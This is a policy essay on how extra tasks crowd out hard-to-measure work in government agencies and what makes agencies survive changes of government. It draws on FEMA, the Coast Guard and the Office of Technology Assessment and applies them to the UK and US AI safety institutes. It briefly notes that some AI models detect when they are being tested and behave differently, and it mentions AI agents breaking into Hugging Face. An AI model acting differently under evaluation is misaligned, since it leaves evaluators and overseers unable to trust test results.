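Employers can also change who does what. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers should make one person responsible for each task, and give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. They also found that side work should be restricted most strictly when the main job is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission can safely run a few errands, because the commission is a reason to return to selling. Staff who look for hazards have no similar incentive, because their work is hard to measure, so they are the last people an institute should lend to other projects.

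The paper's evidence comes from business. Studies of American electronics firms, for example, found that the firms tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent agents when individual sales were hard to measure. This supports the reasoning about firms but is weak evidence about government scientists, who do not earn a bonus for each report.

### Agencies with many goals

Legislators and presidents can nevertheless reward or punish an agency by raising or cutting its budget, widening its powers, dismissing its head or summoning its officials to an unpleasant hearing. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied the multitask model to American agencies on this basis, while accepting that these incentives are cruder than a company's and take up politicians' time. Biber concluded that agencies will do worst on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with goals that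 are easier to measure.

The Food and Drug Administration has to check new drugs carefully and also approve them quickly. A delay is much easier to see than the harm that a careful check prevents. Overseers cannot be sure of the staff's motives, so they judge staff by what is visible. Even staff who share their overseers' goals can therefore neglect a task that is hard to measure, without being lazy or under pressure from industry.

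An agency could solve this by finding better measures. Biber thought that this would often fail, partly because some things are so hard to observe. Federal land agencies, for example, must protect endangered species, which are difficult to count because they are scarce and tend to hide. The problem is even harder for AI evaluators, because some models detect signs that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

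Even without bonuses, officials who want a better job later have a reason to do well now. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, modeled this incentive and found that it weakens when an agency pursues several missions, and weakens further when those missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders are unsure which ones the agency is really pursuing.

If someone with a single job has a poor year, their employer can infer something about their ability. If they divided the year between testing models, assessing grant applications and briefing ministers, poor test results might only mean that the other work came first. Good results are also harder to interpret, so extra effort on any one task does less for their reputation.

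Dewatripont and his co-authors also concluded that agencies with several missions receive less autonomy. The agency heads Wilson described feared losing autonomy too. A director who accepts every request in order to gain influence may therefore end up with less freedom. But officials in the model have stronger incentives when they specialize, so a large institute has some room to grow. An institute with five tasks and five specialized teams should do better than one where everybody does a little of each. Committed safety researchers may also need less of a career incentive than the officials in the model.

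### The Homeland Security merger

The creation of the US Department of Homeland Security is probably the best-known case of new tasks crowding out old ones. In 2002 Congress merged 22 agencies into the department, which opened the following year with nearly a quarter of a million employees. It took in customs officers, the Coast Guard and an animal disease laboratory. Many of the merged agencies had duties unrelated to terrorism.

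President George W. Bush at first opposed a new homeland security department, then proposed a larger one than anyone else had. In *Crisis Bureaucracy*, Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) argue that he changed course partly to avoid losing a major vote in Congress, but more because the merger served his domestic aims. The merged agencies received new security duties without a promise of more money, so they had to take resources from older work such as environmental protection, which the administration could not have cut openly without a fight.

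The evidence that the Bush administration wanted to weaken the older duties is indirect. The administration pressed for the largest possible department even though some of its own aides had warned that a merger could harm security. It promised that the reorganization would cost nothing extra. It was also willing to consider adding the nuclear and aviation regulators, which makes little sense if its only aim was to stop terrorists. Cohen and colleagues admit that they cannot establish how far Bush and his advisers consciously planned the weakening.

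Before the September 11 attacks, the Coast Guard spent about 62 percent of its operating hours on work other than homeland security, according to *Running Aground* (Cuéllar, 2007). In the year to March 2003, its boats and aircraft spent a third fewer hours protecting marine life, 43 percent fewer on marine safety, and 64 percent fewer on preventing pollution. By 2005, its security hours had risen by 1,200 percent.

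These figures are weaker evidence against the merger than they seem, because the Coast Guard joined the department only at the end of that year. The new duties it took on within days of the attacks must have caused most of the fall. Cuéllar argues that the merger then made the change last. Annual spending on marine environmental protection fell from over $250 million in 2001 to under $150 million in 2005, but this doesn't separate the effect of the merger from that of the new duties. The Coast Guard later reported slight increases in some of its older work.

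A defender of the administration could also say that moving boats from fishing grounds to ports was the right decision after an attack that killed almost 3,000 people. Fewer hours need not mean worse results, and some Coast Guard officials said they were still meeting their targets. But one target was the share of fishing crews that obeyed the rules, which the Coast Guard measured only on the boats it boarded. If it boarded fewer boats, that share could rise even while illegal fishing grew.

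Politicians can overload an agency without reorganizing it. According to Cuéllar, Congress pressed the federal firearms bureau to help with more criminal cases without giving it matching resources. Between 1973 and 1994, the number of licensed gun dealers rose from about 152,000 to 251,000, while the number of inspectors fell from 826 to 800. The bureau inspected 54.7 percent of dealers in 1969 and 4.8 percent in 1998. The growth in dealers explains only part of that fall. A government that disliked safety testing could do the same to an AI institute by sending it more work each year while praising it in public.

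### What happened to FEMA

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which responds to natural disasters, lost money in the merger. Perrow (2005) reports in *Using Organizations* that it also lost its place in the cabinet and its control over grants that helped states prepare for emergencies. Three out of four of those grants then went to counterterrorism. In a survey of 84 unionized staff, 80 percent said that FEMA had become a poorer agency, and 60 percent would have left for another agency at the same salary.

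Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in August 2005. FEMA turned away volunteer doctors because they lacked a state license, and refused to send help until local officials submitted the right forms, even though the officials' fax machines no longer worked. Perrow thought this rigidity was a sign that the agency had lost its experienced people and its confidence.

Factors other than the merger could also explain FEMA's poor response to Katrina. The hurricane might have overwhelmed even a healthy agency, and FEMA had seemed to cope reasonably well with four hurricanes in Florida in 2004, a year after the merger. Its director, Michael Brown, had little experience of disasters. The administration had also announced in February 2001, before the terrorist attacks and two years before the merger, that it would end a successful program to protect buildings.

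FEMA's earlier history also suggests that leaders can divert an agency without moving it into another department. Under President Reagan, FEMA was independent but spent heavily on preparing for nuclear war and built a communications network so secret that its disaster staff could not use it. It responded badly to hurricanes in 1989 and 1992, then recovered under James Lee Witt, an experienced disaster manager whom President Clinton appointed in 1993. Perrow, who favored the view that FEMA had deteriorated, wrote that much more research was needed. The diversion to terrorism probably worsened the response to Katrina, but nobody has shown by how much.

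The merger may even have helped by reducing congressional influence over disaster spending. Before it, states whose members of Congress sat on FEMA's oversight committees received more disaster money. *The Political Economy of FEMA*, a Mercatus Center paper, found that this advantage disappeared between the merger and Katrina. States that mattered politically to the president still had more declared disasters.

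Taking tasks away from an agency can cause trouble too. The Hudson Institute (2006) recorded critics' worries that, if the department separated preparedness from disaster response as planned, FEMA would no longer know enough about the states' emergency plans to carry them out. In the multitask model's terms, each task made the other easier. Congress returned much of the preparedness work to FEMA later in 2006.

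Americans still disagree about whether FEMA's main problem is its range of tasks or its leaders. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Case for Focusing FEMA’s Mission* (2025) blames an "ever-expanding mission" for distracting the agency from true disasters. The American Prospect (2025), a left-leaning magazine, points to yet another unqualified head. Both could be right, since a weak leader is less able to refuse new tasks.

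### What the AI institutes have taken on

Both AI institutes have added tasks since November 2023. The British institute was founded to minimize surprise, and the American one to advance the science of AI safety. The table shows how well each task fits its institute's founding aim.

| Task | UK institute | US center | Does it serve the original purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | Founding task, November 2023 | Founding task; first agreements with developers, August 2024 | Yes |
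| Shared tools and evidence | Inspect software and an international science report, May 2024 | Work with outside scientists, from 2024 | Yes |
| Research grants | Grants on society's resilience to AI, announced May 2024; Challenge Fund and Alignment Project, 2025 | No program on the British scale | Yes, mostly |
| Societal effects | Founding task; bias dropped in February 2025, other subjects added in May 2025 | Work on labeling synthetic content, until March 2025 | Partly |
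| Crime | Joint team with the Home Office, February 2025 | No separate team | Partly |
| Foreign models | Hacking tests of two Chinese models, 2026 | Task from June 2025; DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Yes for security flaws, less so for national rankings |
| Standards | Promise of details on international standards, November 2026 | Initiative on standards for AI agents, early 2026 | Partly |
| Opposing foreign regulation | Not a task | Task from June 2025 | No |

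The tasks the British institute added early on were mostly justified. In May 2024 Hogarth wrote that the next models might be able to act for their users instead of just giving them information, and that the institute was already building tests for such agents. Two years later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. An institute that had tested only chatbots would have been much less prepared for that.

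The AI Security Institute's tests of Chinese models also serve its founding purpose well. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. When a closed model shows a new ability, ministers can use this gap to estimate how long it will be before criminals can run a model with the same ability on their own computers, beyond any developer's control.

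The work on crime is further from the original plan. That plan covered AI-assisted hacking, but fraud and child sexual abuse are familiar harms that the Home Office already had a duty to fight. The institute can contribute knowledge that the police lack. It can also expect a steady flow of requests, because crimes have victims and appear in statistics, unlike hazards that nobody has discovered yet.

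Money and staff have made it easier for the British institute to take on its added tasks. Its technical team has more than tripled since May 2024, to over 100 people. The institute does not publish how many of them work on each task, so outsiders can't tell whether the search for unexpected hazards has grown too.

The US center's position is more like the Coast Guard's. The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). Meanwhile, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it a long list of new tasks, including monitoring AI progress abroad, bringing experts into government and representing American interests in international standards bodies.

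IFP estimated that developing tests and standards would cost $24.6 million a year, and running tests and monitoring the field another $13.7 million. The remaining tasks, computing and support staff brought the total to as much as $84 million. A minimal version that dropped many secondary tasks would need $26 million. The center's budget was about $15 million, less than a fifth of the full amount and not enough for even the minimal version. IFP wants Congress to spend more, so its estimates may be high.

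The Action Plan recommends these tasks without making them legally binding, so the center can leave some undone. The multitask model suggests it would drop work that officials would be slow to notice was missing. They would notice if the center sent nobody to a standards meeting or didn't evaluate a prominent Chinese model, but they would be much slower to notice that nobody had spent the month looking for a danger that was not on the list. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise the center's funding to $27 million, which would ease the pressure, though part of the increase is for assessing Chinese models and AI progress abroad.

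### The case for a wider British role

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued in November 2026 that the British institute should do more than test models before release. Their main reason was that it had lost access to new American models for 17 days in September and October. They also saw growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits. An institute with other valuable work would be less exposed if developers stopped cooperating.

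One proposal is for the institute to support Britain's AI assurance industry, the companies that check AI systems for their buyers and users. The institute could develop Inspect into a common standard, which would lower costs for new firms, and help the government decide what checks to require when it buys AI for vital infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify firms that met those requirements. The industry adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and the government has estimated that it could add nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right policies. That forecast assumes extraordinary growth, so it is a weak basis for reorganizing a safety institute.

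Cavanaugh and Camilleri also propose that the institute work with ARIA, the research agency, on more research into verification (checking whether others are keeping an agreement about AI) and into tracing what AI agents have done. They think the two AI superpowers might both accept Britain as an honest broker because it is not one of them. This research is close to the institute's existing skills and would still be useful if developers withheld their models.

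They say that supporting an industry would take the institute beyond its remit as a security research body and would need "a conscious political decision". They warn against overstretching the technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset, and say that the institute should not become a research funder or lead the use of AI in public services. But the institute already funds research through schemes such as the Alignment Project. Grants may be one of the safer additions, since they use more money than staff time and pay outsiders to work on problems that the institute's own testers cannot get to.

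Under the multitask model, some parts of the plan would displace more testing than others. Improving Inspect should displace little, because it helps the institute's own testers as well as private firms. Writing purchasing rules and advising companies would help the testers much less, and ministers could easily count the firms certified and the jobs created. Promoting an industry while testing its products would also create conflicts of interest. If private firms eventually took over routine checks, the institute's staff would have more time for unfamiliar hazards. Until then, the same hundred or so people who now do the testing would also have to train those firms.

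## Surviving a change of government

Extra tasks can win an institute allies, which it needs most when new leaders decide which of their predecessors' bodies to keep. Researchers have followed more than a thousand American and British public bodies through such changes and found that closures are common. They disagree about whether a statute helps a body survive, at what age it is most at risk, and how much a change of governing party matters.

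### The yearly risk of closure

A termination hazard is the chance that a government abolishes an organization during a year, given that it existed when the year began. If a government abolishes ten of 100 organizations in the first year and nine in the second, the hazard is 10 percent in both years, because only 90 organizations remained at the start of the second.

Small yearly risks add up. A body that faces a steady hazard of 5 percent has this chance of lasting ten years:

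0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, or 60 percent

Suppose a hostile president doubles the hazard to 10 percent for one four-year term. The chance of lasting ten years is then:

0.95⁶ × 0.90⁴ = 0.48, or 48 percent

The result is the same whether the hostile term comes early or late in the decade.

Many bodies are still alive when a study ends, and nobody knows how long they will last. If researchers averaged only the ages of those that had closed, lives would look too short. Most of them therefore use a Cox model, which compares each body that closes with all the others that reached the same age:

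hazard at age *t* = *h*₀(*t*) × e^(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the ordinary hazard at that age. Each *x* is 1 if a circumstance, such as a hostile president, applies and 0 if it doesn't. Each *b* is the estimated effect of that circumstance. A *b* of 0.69 doubles the hazard, because e^0.69 is about 2. A negative *b* lowers it. When two circumstances apply, their effects on the hazard multiply.

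### When a public body counts as dead

Governments often close an agency but keep much of its work, so researchers disagree about which changes count as an agency's death. Libgober (2023) quotes Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, who compared the dispute to an autopsy at which one doctor insists the patient is still alive.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) counts an American agency as dead only if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. An agency that was only renamed, or that moved whole into a larger one, still counts as alive. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) counts any merger or split as a death, but not a new name with some new duties.

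Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, used a broader definition of termination because they were interested in trust. Companies and the public learn what to expect from a particular regulator, and have to start again with its successor. In 2003 the British government dissolved the Apple and Pear Research Council and gave its work to the Horticultural Development Council. Greasley and Hanretty recorded the first council as terminated and the second as surviving, even though the first council's work was to continue.

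By Lewis's test, the American AI center has survived, since it changed its name but never left NIST. The British institute is harder to classify because between July 2024 and December 2026 it got a new name and a new host and gave up its work on bias. A comparison of only those two dates would show all three changes that Lewis required to count an agency as ended, but Lewis's exception for agencies that move intact would probably apply.

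Both institutes were renamed in 2025, but developers went on sharing models with them, which suggests that their reputations survived. Greasley and Hanretty mention renaming among the breaks that wipe out a reputation, so by their reasoning both institutes might have ended that year.

### How many bodies close

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) seemed to confirm the common belief that public bodies hardly ever close. Kaufman listed 175 bodies that existed inside American executive departments in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85 percent, were still present in 1973.

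Kaufman's method made closures look rarer than they were. He compared 1923 with 1973, so he missed every agency created and closed between those years, as most wartime offices were. Lewis also points out that Kaufman left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may not last as long.

Lewis's summary of Kaufman's result makes closure look even rarer than it was, because it gives 27 closures among 421 agencies. Of those 421, 246 were newer agencies that Kaufman counted because they still existed in 1973, so all 27 closures were among the other 175.

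To avoid these gaps, Lewis used the US government's official manual to follow 426 agencies, all created between 1946 and 1997, from their start. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. The article gives this share as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, which is the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the research.

Boin and colleagues studied a narrower group, the 63 federal bodies that Franklin Roosevelt's government set up between 1933 and 1936 to fight the Depression. These bodies are closer to emergency taskforces than most of Lewis's agencies are. Greasley and Hanretty studied 723 British bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers, including regulators, tribunals and expert committees.

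| Study | Bodies | Period | Ended | Average yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 American bodies alive in 1923 | 1923–1973 | 27 (15%) | 0.3% |
| Lewis | 426 American agencies founded from 1946 | 1946–1997 | 251 (59%) | 3.8% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 New Deal bodies | 1933–2007 | 47 (75%) | 2.5% |
| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 British arm's-length bodies | 1985–2008 | 420 (58%) | 7.4% |

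Kaufman's hazard in the table is the steady rate that would leave 148 of 175 bodies after 50 years. The other three hazards are the number of endings divided by the total years the bodies were observed. Lewis's rate is more than ten times Kaufman's, mostly because they chose agencies differently. The British rate is the highest, partly because the definition of death is broad and partly because nearly half the observations are of advisory committees, which have few staff and rarely have their own budget.

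None of these groups would have included an AI institute. Lewis left out research bodies such as the National Institute of Mental Health, and offices too small for the government manual. Greasley and Hanretty left out units that ministers run directly, and the AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of a government department. It is probably easier to close than a typical arm's-length regulator, because ministers would have no separate legal body to dissolve.

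### A new party in power

Lewis found that politics had a strong effect on which American agencies closed. An agency's risk of closing at any given time was about 67 percent higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president who was in office when the agency was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both the White House and Congress, because the agency's defenders then had less power to block its closure. A change of majority in the House of Representatives made little difference by itself.

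An agency was most at risk when it passed from complete control by one party to complete control by the other. Lewis estimates that its hazard was then 236 percent higher than under the party that created it, but this figure seems to come from adding the separate percentages together. Effects multiply in a Cox model, so Lewis's published coefficients imply an increase of about 180 percent. The effect is still large, and Lewis estimates that it made an agency about 20 percent less likely to survive ten years.

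Opponents were less of a threat to the New Deal bodies. Democrats had created them, and a Democratic president and Congress abolished 83 percent of those that ended. More than half were gone within 12 years, before Republicans controlled either the White House or Congress. Democrats held power for most of that time, so they had most of the opportunities to abolish them. But many of the bodies had finished their work. The eight that gave relief to the poor and unemployed lasted about eight years on average, because the need for them passed.

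In Britain, the political distance between a government and the one that had founded an agency had almost no effect on the agency's risk of closure, even though a new governing party should matter more there than in the United States, because a government with a parliamentary majority faces no separately elected president who could stop it. Greasley and Hanretty measured this distance by estimating each government's position between left and right from its budget speeches. Their estimate of the effect is quite precise, since a typical difference in distance (one standard deviation) would change the risk by at most about 12 percent in either direction. Right-leaning governments did close more agencies, regardless of who had founded them.

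Greasley and Hanretty suggest that British parties may spare each other's agencies for fear of retaliation, or that agencies adapt enough to satisfy new ministers. But their data have a serious weakness on this point, because Britain's governing party changed only once between 1985 and 2008, when Labour won in 1997. A cautious Labour government that wanted to reassure business could have produced the same result.

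*The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, covers Britain's executive agencies, which carry out services for a department under its ministers, from 1989 to 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than others, and replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that depended less on money from the government's budget were somewhat less likely to close.

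The two British results are compatible, because a minister can want to replace a predecessor's work even when both belong to the same party. The results also concern different types of agency. Governments set up arm's-length regulators to reassure investors and the public, so closing one damages the government's credibility more than closing an executive agency does.

Ministers control the AI Security Institute directly, as they do an executive agency, but its value to developers and foreign governments depends on its reputation. The findings of James and colleagues suggest that good test results would not be enough to save it if a minister wanted something new.

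### Statutes and end dates

Lewis found that American agencies created by statute closed about half as often as those the executive branch created alone. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, sorted most of the same agencies into finer categories. Agencies created by statute had a hazard of closure about 65 percent lower than those created by a president's executive order, while agencies created by a department's own order had a hazard about 32 percent lower. Both AI institutes most resemble the agencies created by departments, so these figures suggest that a statute would be associated with roughly half their present hazard.

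A statute may explain only part of an agency's survival. An agency needs many supporters to get an act through Congress, and those supporters might have protected it without one. Researchers can't assign statutes to agencies at random, so Lewis's figure is probably closer to an upper limit on the law's effect than to the effect itself.

Boin and colleagues found that statutes had no significant effect on the survival of the New Deal bodies after allowing for other differences. Bodies created by statute lasted 37 years on average, against 23 for the rest, but a sample of 63 is too small to separate the effect of a statute from everything else. The study's main estimate is consistent with a statute doing anything from halving the risk of termination to more than doubling it. Lewis's result is just inside that range, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

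The evidence on end dates is similar. Lewis found that temporary agencies had about 3.6 times the termination hazard of others, as expected, since many of them closed on schedule. Eleven of the New Deal bodies had an official end date, and Boin and colleagues found no clear effect on how long they lasted, though the range of uncertainty again includes Lewis's figure. Boin and colleagues suggest that an end date might even protect a young body for a while, since opponents have little reason to attack something that is due to close anyway.

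The New Deal data are also mixed on whether an institute is safer close to the president. Boin and colleagues at first found that closeness helped a body survive for about its first four and a half years and hurt it afterwards. But when they measured distance more simply, bodies outside the president's office and cabinet departments did better for the first 14 years and worse afterwards. These results are too unstable to show whether the British institute's move to the prime minister's office has made it safer.

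### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology, was established by statute and had most of the other protections that designers of public bodies recommend. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, and appointed a director for a six-year term. The bill now before Congress would give the American AI center neither a bipartisan board nor a director with a fixed term.

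The office lasted 23 years. Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994, having promised to shrink the government. Their leaders said that Congress should cut its own spending first. They removed the office's budget of about $22 million the next year, and it closed that September. Carpenter and Lewis add that many Republicans resented the office's expansion beyond its original charter, into subjects such as health care. Democrats had overlooked this expansion while they held the majority, but it became an argument for closing the office once Republicans took control.

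The office needed a new appropriation from Congress every year, so opponents could close it by leaving the money out once. The statute set no minimum budget and required nobody to use the office's advice. Lewis's data list the office as closed in 1995, although Congress never repealed the act.

An unrepealed statute is still useful because Congress could reopen the office by funding it. House appropriators proposed $6 million to do so in 2019, but the final spending law left it out. Even with the money, a new director would have had to recruit an entire staff, since the original experts had left 24 years earlier.

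Closing an agency often saves less than politicians expect. Carpenter and Lewis found that American agencies were less likely to close when the federal deficit was large. They attribute this to the cost of closing an agency, which includes severance pay, moving staff, and finding someone else to do work the law still requires. In 1996 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary made the same argument against abolishing the Energy Department.

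That protection was weak for the Office of Technology Assessment because Congress could do without its reports. It would also be weak for the AI institutes, because they pay no benefits and the law doesn't require their testing. A finance minister who closed one could therefore save nearly its whole budget, at least until an AI system caused damage that testing might have prevented.

### Britain in 2024

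Labour defeated the Conservatives in the general election of 4 July 2024, when the AI Safety Institute was eight months old. Rishi Sunak, the outgoing prime minister, had founded the institute and often cited it as an achievement. The institute kept its name, its chair and its place in the science department, and the new government planned to establish it in law.

A month after the election, Labour shelved £1.3 billion of computing plans it had inherited, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying the Conservatives had never set the money aside. It revived the supercomputer a year later. But the institute cost much less, and Labour had promised in its manifesto to regulate the companies that build the most powerful models, so it would need people who understood those models.

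This agrees with Greasley and Hanretty's finding that British governments do not single out their opponents' agencies. A single case adds little to their evidence, but it covers a second change of governing party. The new name came seven months after the election. A minister who wants to make a mark can rename a body much more easily than close it, and renaming keeps the experts.

### The United States in 2025

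The American transition was harder for the institute. Much of the policy behind it came from President Biden's order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The revocation did not close the institute, which the Commerce Department had set up inside an agency with its own long-standing legal powers.

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in early February, less than three weeks after the inauguration. Kelly had been an economic adviser in Biden's White House, so the new Republican administration had an obvious reason to want someone else. The public record does not show whether it asked Kelly to leave. Later that month, Reuters reported that Vice President JD Vance's delegation to an AI summit in Paris would include no technical staff from the institute, although the institute had led much of the American cooperation with foreign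 testers.

For some weeks the institute looked more vulnerable than it turned out to be. Its testers almost certainly escaped the March dismissals at NIST, and in June the Commerce Secretary renamed the institute and included it in the administration's plans. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, later said that it had performed "many of the same functions" under both presidents, MeriTalk reported.

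Republicans could treat the center's work as partly their own, which helped it survive. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group that supports the center, traced NIST's evaluation of advanced AI back to Trump's first term and noted that the president's budget plan would maintain funding for AI research. The group had good reason to describe the center in terms the new president would like. Still, a body whose work both parties can claim to have started is less likely to become a target than one associated with a single president.

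Kelly's departure also shows that an agency can remain at risk after surviving one transition. The center's later crises over its leadership and publications came in 2026, under the president who had renamed it. Lewis's political variables would not change in that period, since the same party held the White House and Congress throughout.

### Britain in 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026. Labour stayed in power, but the change disrupted the institute more than the election had, because Burnham abolished its department within days. A study that looked only at parties would miss this disruption, so James and colleagues' focus on individual leaders fits this case better.

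Two conditions made closure unlikely. Manthorpe reported before Burnham took office that Burnham's team thought the government was already getting a lot right on AI. A new leader has little reason to spend time closing a body he has no quarrel with. The institute also had no strong connection with the leader Burnham replaced. Cavanaugh and Singer wrote that week that Conservative and Labour governments had both built up Britain's AI expertise. Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's two directors by that November, had been Sunak's adviser on AI.

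The institute moved to the prime minister's office and was soon advising Burnham directly. In July it had survived because of indifference to it, but by the end of the year Burnham was relying on it. This gives the institute a powerful defender, though Burnham's successor may feel less attached to it.

### Organization, staff and purpose

The phrase "the agency survived" can mean that the organization still exists, that its experts still work there, or that it still pursues the aim it was created for. In 1995 the new Republican majority in Congress targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department. The Bureau of Mines lost its budget, and more than 1,200 employees lost their jobs within three months. The National Biological Service stopped being a separate agency, but most of its people and work moved to the US Geological Survey. The Geological Survey carried on as before.

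For the biologists, the closure of their agency was probably more like a change of employer. Nearly the opposite happened to the US Digital Service thirty years later. It kept its place in the White House but lost most of its staff and its original purpose. A count of surviving organizations would show two closures and one survival, but not these differences.

| Change of leader | Organization | Staff | Purpose |
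|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, July 2024: Sunak to Starmer | Kept its host; new name after seven months | The chair stayed and the technical team grew | Mostly kept, though ministers later dropped bias |
| United States, January 2025: Biden to Trump | Stayed in NIST; new name after about four months | The director left; testers almost certainly kept their jobs | Testing continued, but the center also had to serve industry |
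| Britain, July 2026: Starmer to Burnham | Kept its name; moved to the prime minister's office | Jade Leung, its technical head, became vice-chair in September | Testing and research on loss of control continued |

In all three cases the organization survived and the technical work continued. The American institute's stated purpose changed the most. It was also the only one whose leadership changed within weeks of a new government taking office, which is consistent with the higher turnover among senior American officials after elections. The record is much less clear about ordinary researchers.

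### How much their survival proves

The institutes' survival so far is weak evidence that they are secure, because most public bodies survive any given year. At the average closure rate for British arm's-length bodies, about 80 percent would last three years, which is as long as the British institute has lasted.

Lewis's coefficients give a rough estimate of the American center's risk of termination in 2025. The Commerce Department created the center under a Democratic president and a Republican House. From January 2025, Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. In Lewis's two main estimates, this combination multiplies the hazard by 2.6 to 3.3. Applied to an average hazard of 3.8 percent, that gives about 10 to 13 percent for the year, so an average agency would have had almost a nine in ten chance of surviving. The center may have been more exposed than average because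 it was small, new and without a statute.

A simple calculation shows how little one should infer. Suppose an institute is either sturdy, with a yearly hazard of 2 percent, or fragile, with a hazard of 12 percent, and that an observer at first thinks both equally likely. A sturdy institute has a 94 percent chance of lasting three years (0.98³) and a fragile one 68 percent (0.88³). After three years of survival, the chance that this institute is sturdy is:

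0.94 ÷ (0.94 + 0.68) = 0.58

The observer should raise their estimate from 50 percent to 58 percent. How an institute survived is more informative than the fact that it did. Burnham broke up a whole department but deliberately kept the institute near him, which is better evidence of support than a year in which no minister thought about it.

### Age and the next elections

Anthony Downs thought that an agency was most likely to be closed soon after its creation and became steadily more secure as it gained allies. Carpenter and Lewis proposed instead that the risk of closure should start low, rise as politicians learn which agencies disappoint them, and fall again once mostly good ones are left. In their account, politicians don't know at first whether a new agency will be loyal and competent, and they learn slowly because agencies seldom make the news except when something goes wrong. Closing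 an agency is costly and almost impossible to reverse, so politicians wait for more evidence.

Using 395 of the agencies in Lewis's collection, Carpenter and Lewis found that the risk of closure peaked about five years after an agency began. A more flexible analysis put the odds of closure in the fifth year at about twice those in the first, but that difference only just passes a lenient statistical test, and closure looked as likely in the second year as in the fifth. The later decline is clearer, since the odds in the fifth year were about two and a half times those in the ninth.

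Of the 63 New Deal bodies, 19 lasted five years or less and 20 lasted at least 50. According to Boin and colleagues, the protections founders gave these bodies had different effects at different ages. Bodies outside any larger agency were more likely to be abolished than those inside one for about their first five and a half years, and less likely after that. A statute or a board might therefore help an institute more once it has earned some support than while it is still unknown.

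For an AI institute, the rare event that politicians learn from could be a disaster involving a model it had tested without finding a serious fault. An older institute with a good record might survive one such failure, while a young one might not. Neither institute has yet faced such a failure.

Both institutes were announced at Bletchley Park in November 2023, so they will turn five in November 2028, the month of the next American presidential election. Britain must hold a general election by August 2029. If Carpenter and Lewis are right about the risk at that age, and Lewis is right about the risk under a new president, the American center could face both within a few months.

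## Rules that could keep an institute focused

Legislators can address these risks before the next elections by writing rules into an institute's founding law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) contains the most detailed set so far. It is a discussion draft that stalled because it would also limit state AI laws, but its clauses show what legislators would include and leave out. The table compares seven rules that designers of public bodies often recommend with what the institutes have now and the draft's provisions for the American center.

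| Rule | Problem it addresses | UK institute | US center | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow purpose in law | Drift and unrelated tasks | No | No | A legal purpose, with 27 duties |
| Fixed-term director, removable only for cause | Dismissal for unwelcome findings | No | No | No |
| Duty to publish | Suppressed results | No | No | Summaries of audits |
| Protected multi-year funding | Budget cuts as a punishment | Multi-year plans that ministers can change | Yearly appropriation | $100 million a year authorized for three years, plus fees |
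| Lasting technical hiring powers | Slow recruitment and low pay | Permissions that the Civil Service Commission can end | Ordinary federal exceptions | Yes, until the section expires |
| Written test for new tasks | Overload | None published | None published | No |
| Review with an expiry date | Survival after the need has passed | No | No | Expiry after three years |

### Purpose, leaders and publication

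Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which forecasts the public finances, is a useful model for giving an institute a narrow legal purpose, partly because it also started as a temporary team. The chancellor, George Osborne, set it up in May 2010 with a small staff in the Treasury building. Within weeks critics accused it of releasing employment forecasts early to help the prime minister in Parliament, and its first head, Alan Budd, left that summer.

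A 2011 act gave Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility one main duty, to examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances. The act also forbids it to consider the effects of any policies except the government's. It therefore can't cost an opposition manifesto for the party that wrote it or attack one for a minister.

A similar act for an AI institute might require it to find and measure serious risks from the most advanced models, and forbid it from promoting the use of AI. The main drawback of such a rule is that the institute could not easily adapt if the problem changed. If Congress had given the wartime malaria office a statute that mentioned only malaria, Joseph Mountin could not have redirected it to other diseases without a new law.

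The American draft, by contrast, sets out 27 duties that the center's director "shall carry out", including listing high-priority occupations for training, studying how AI could help the government fight fraud, and examining the supply of computer chips. The director would have no legal ground for refusing a request in any of those fields. The proposed $100 million a year is more than IFP's highest estimate for the center's present tasks, but the draft also adds the large task of licensing private auditors.

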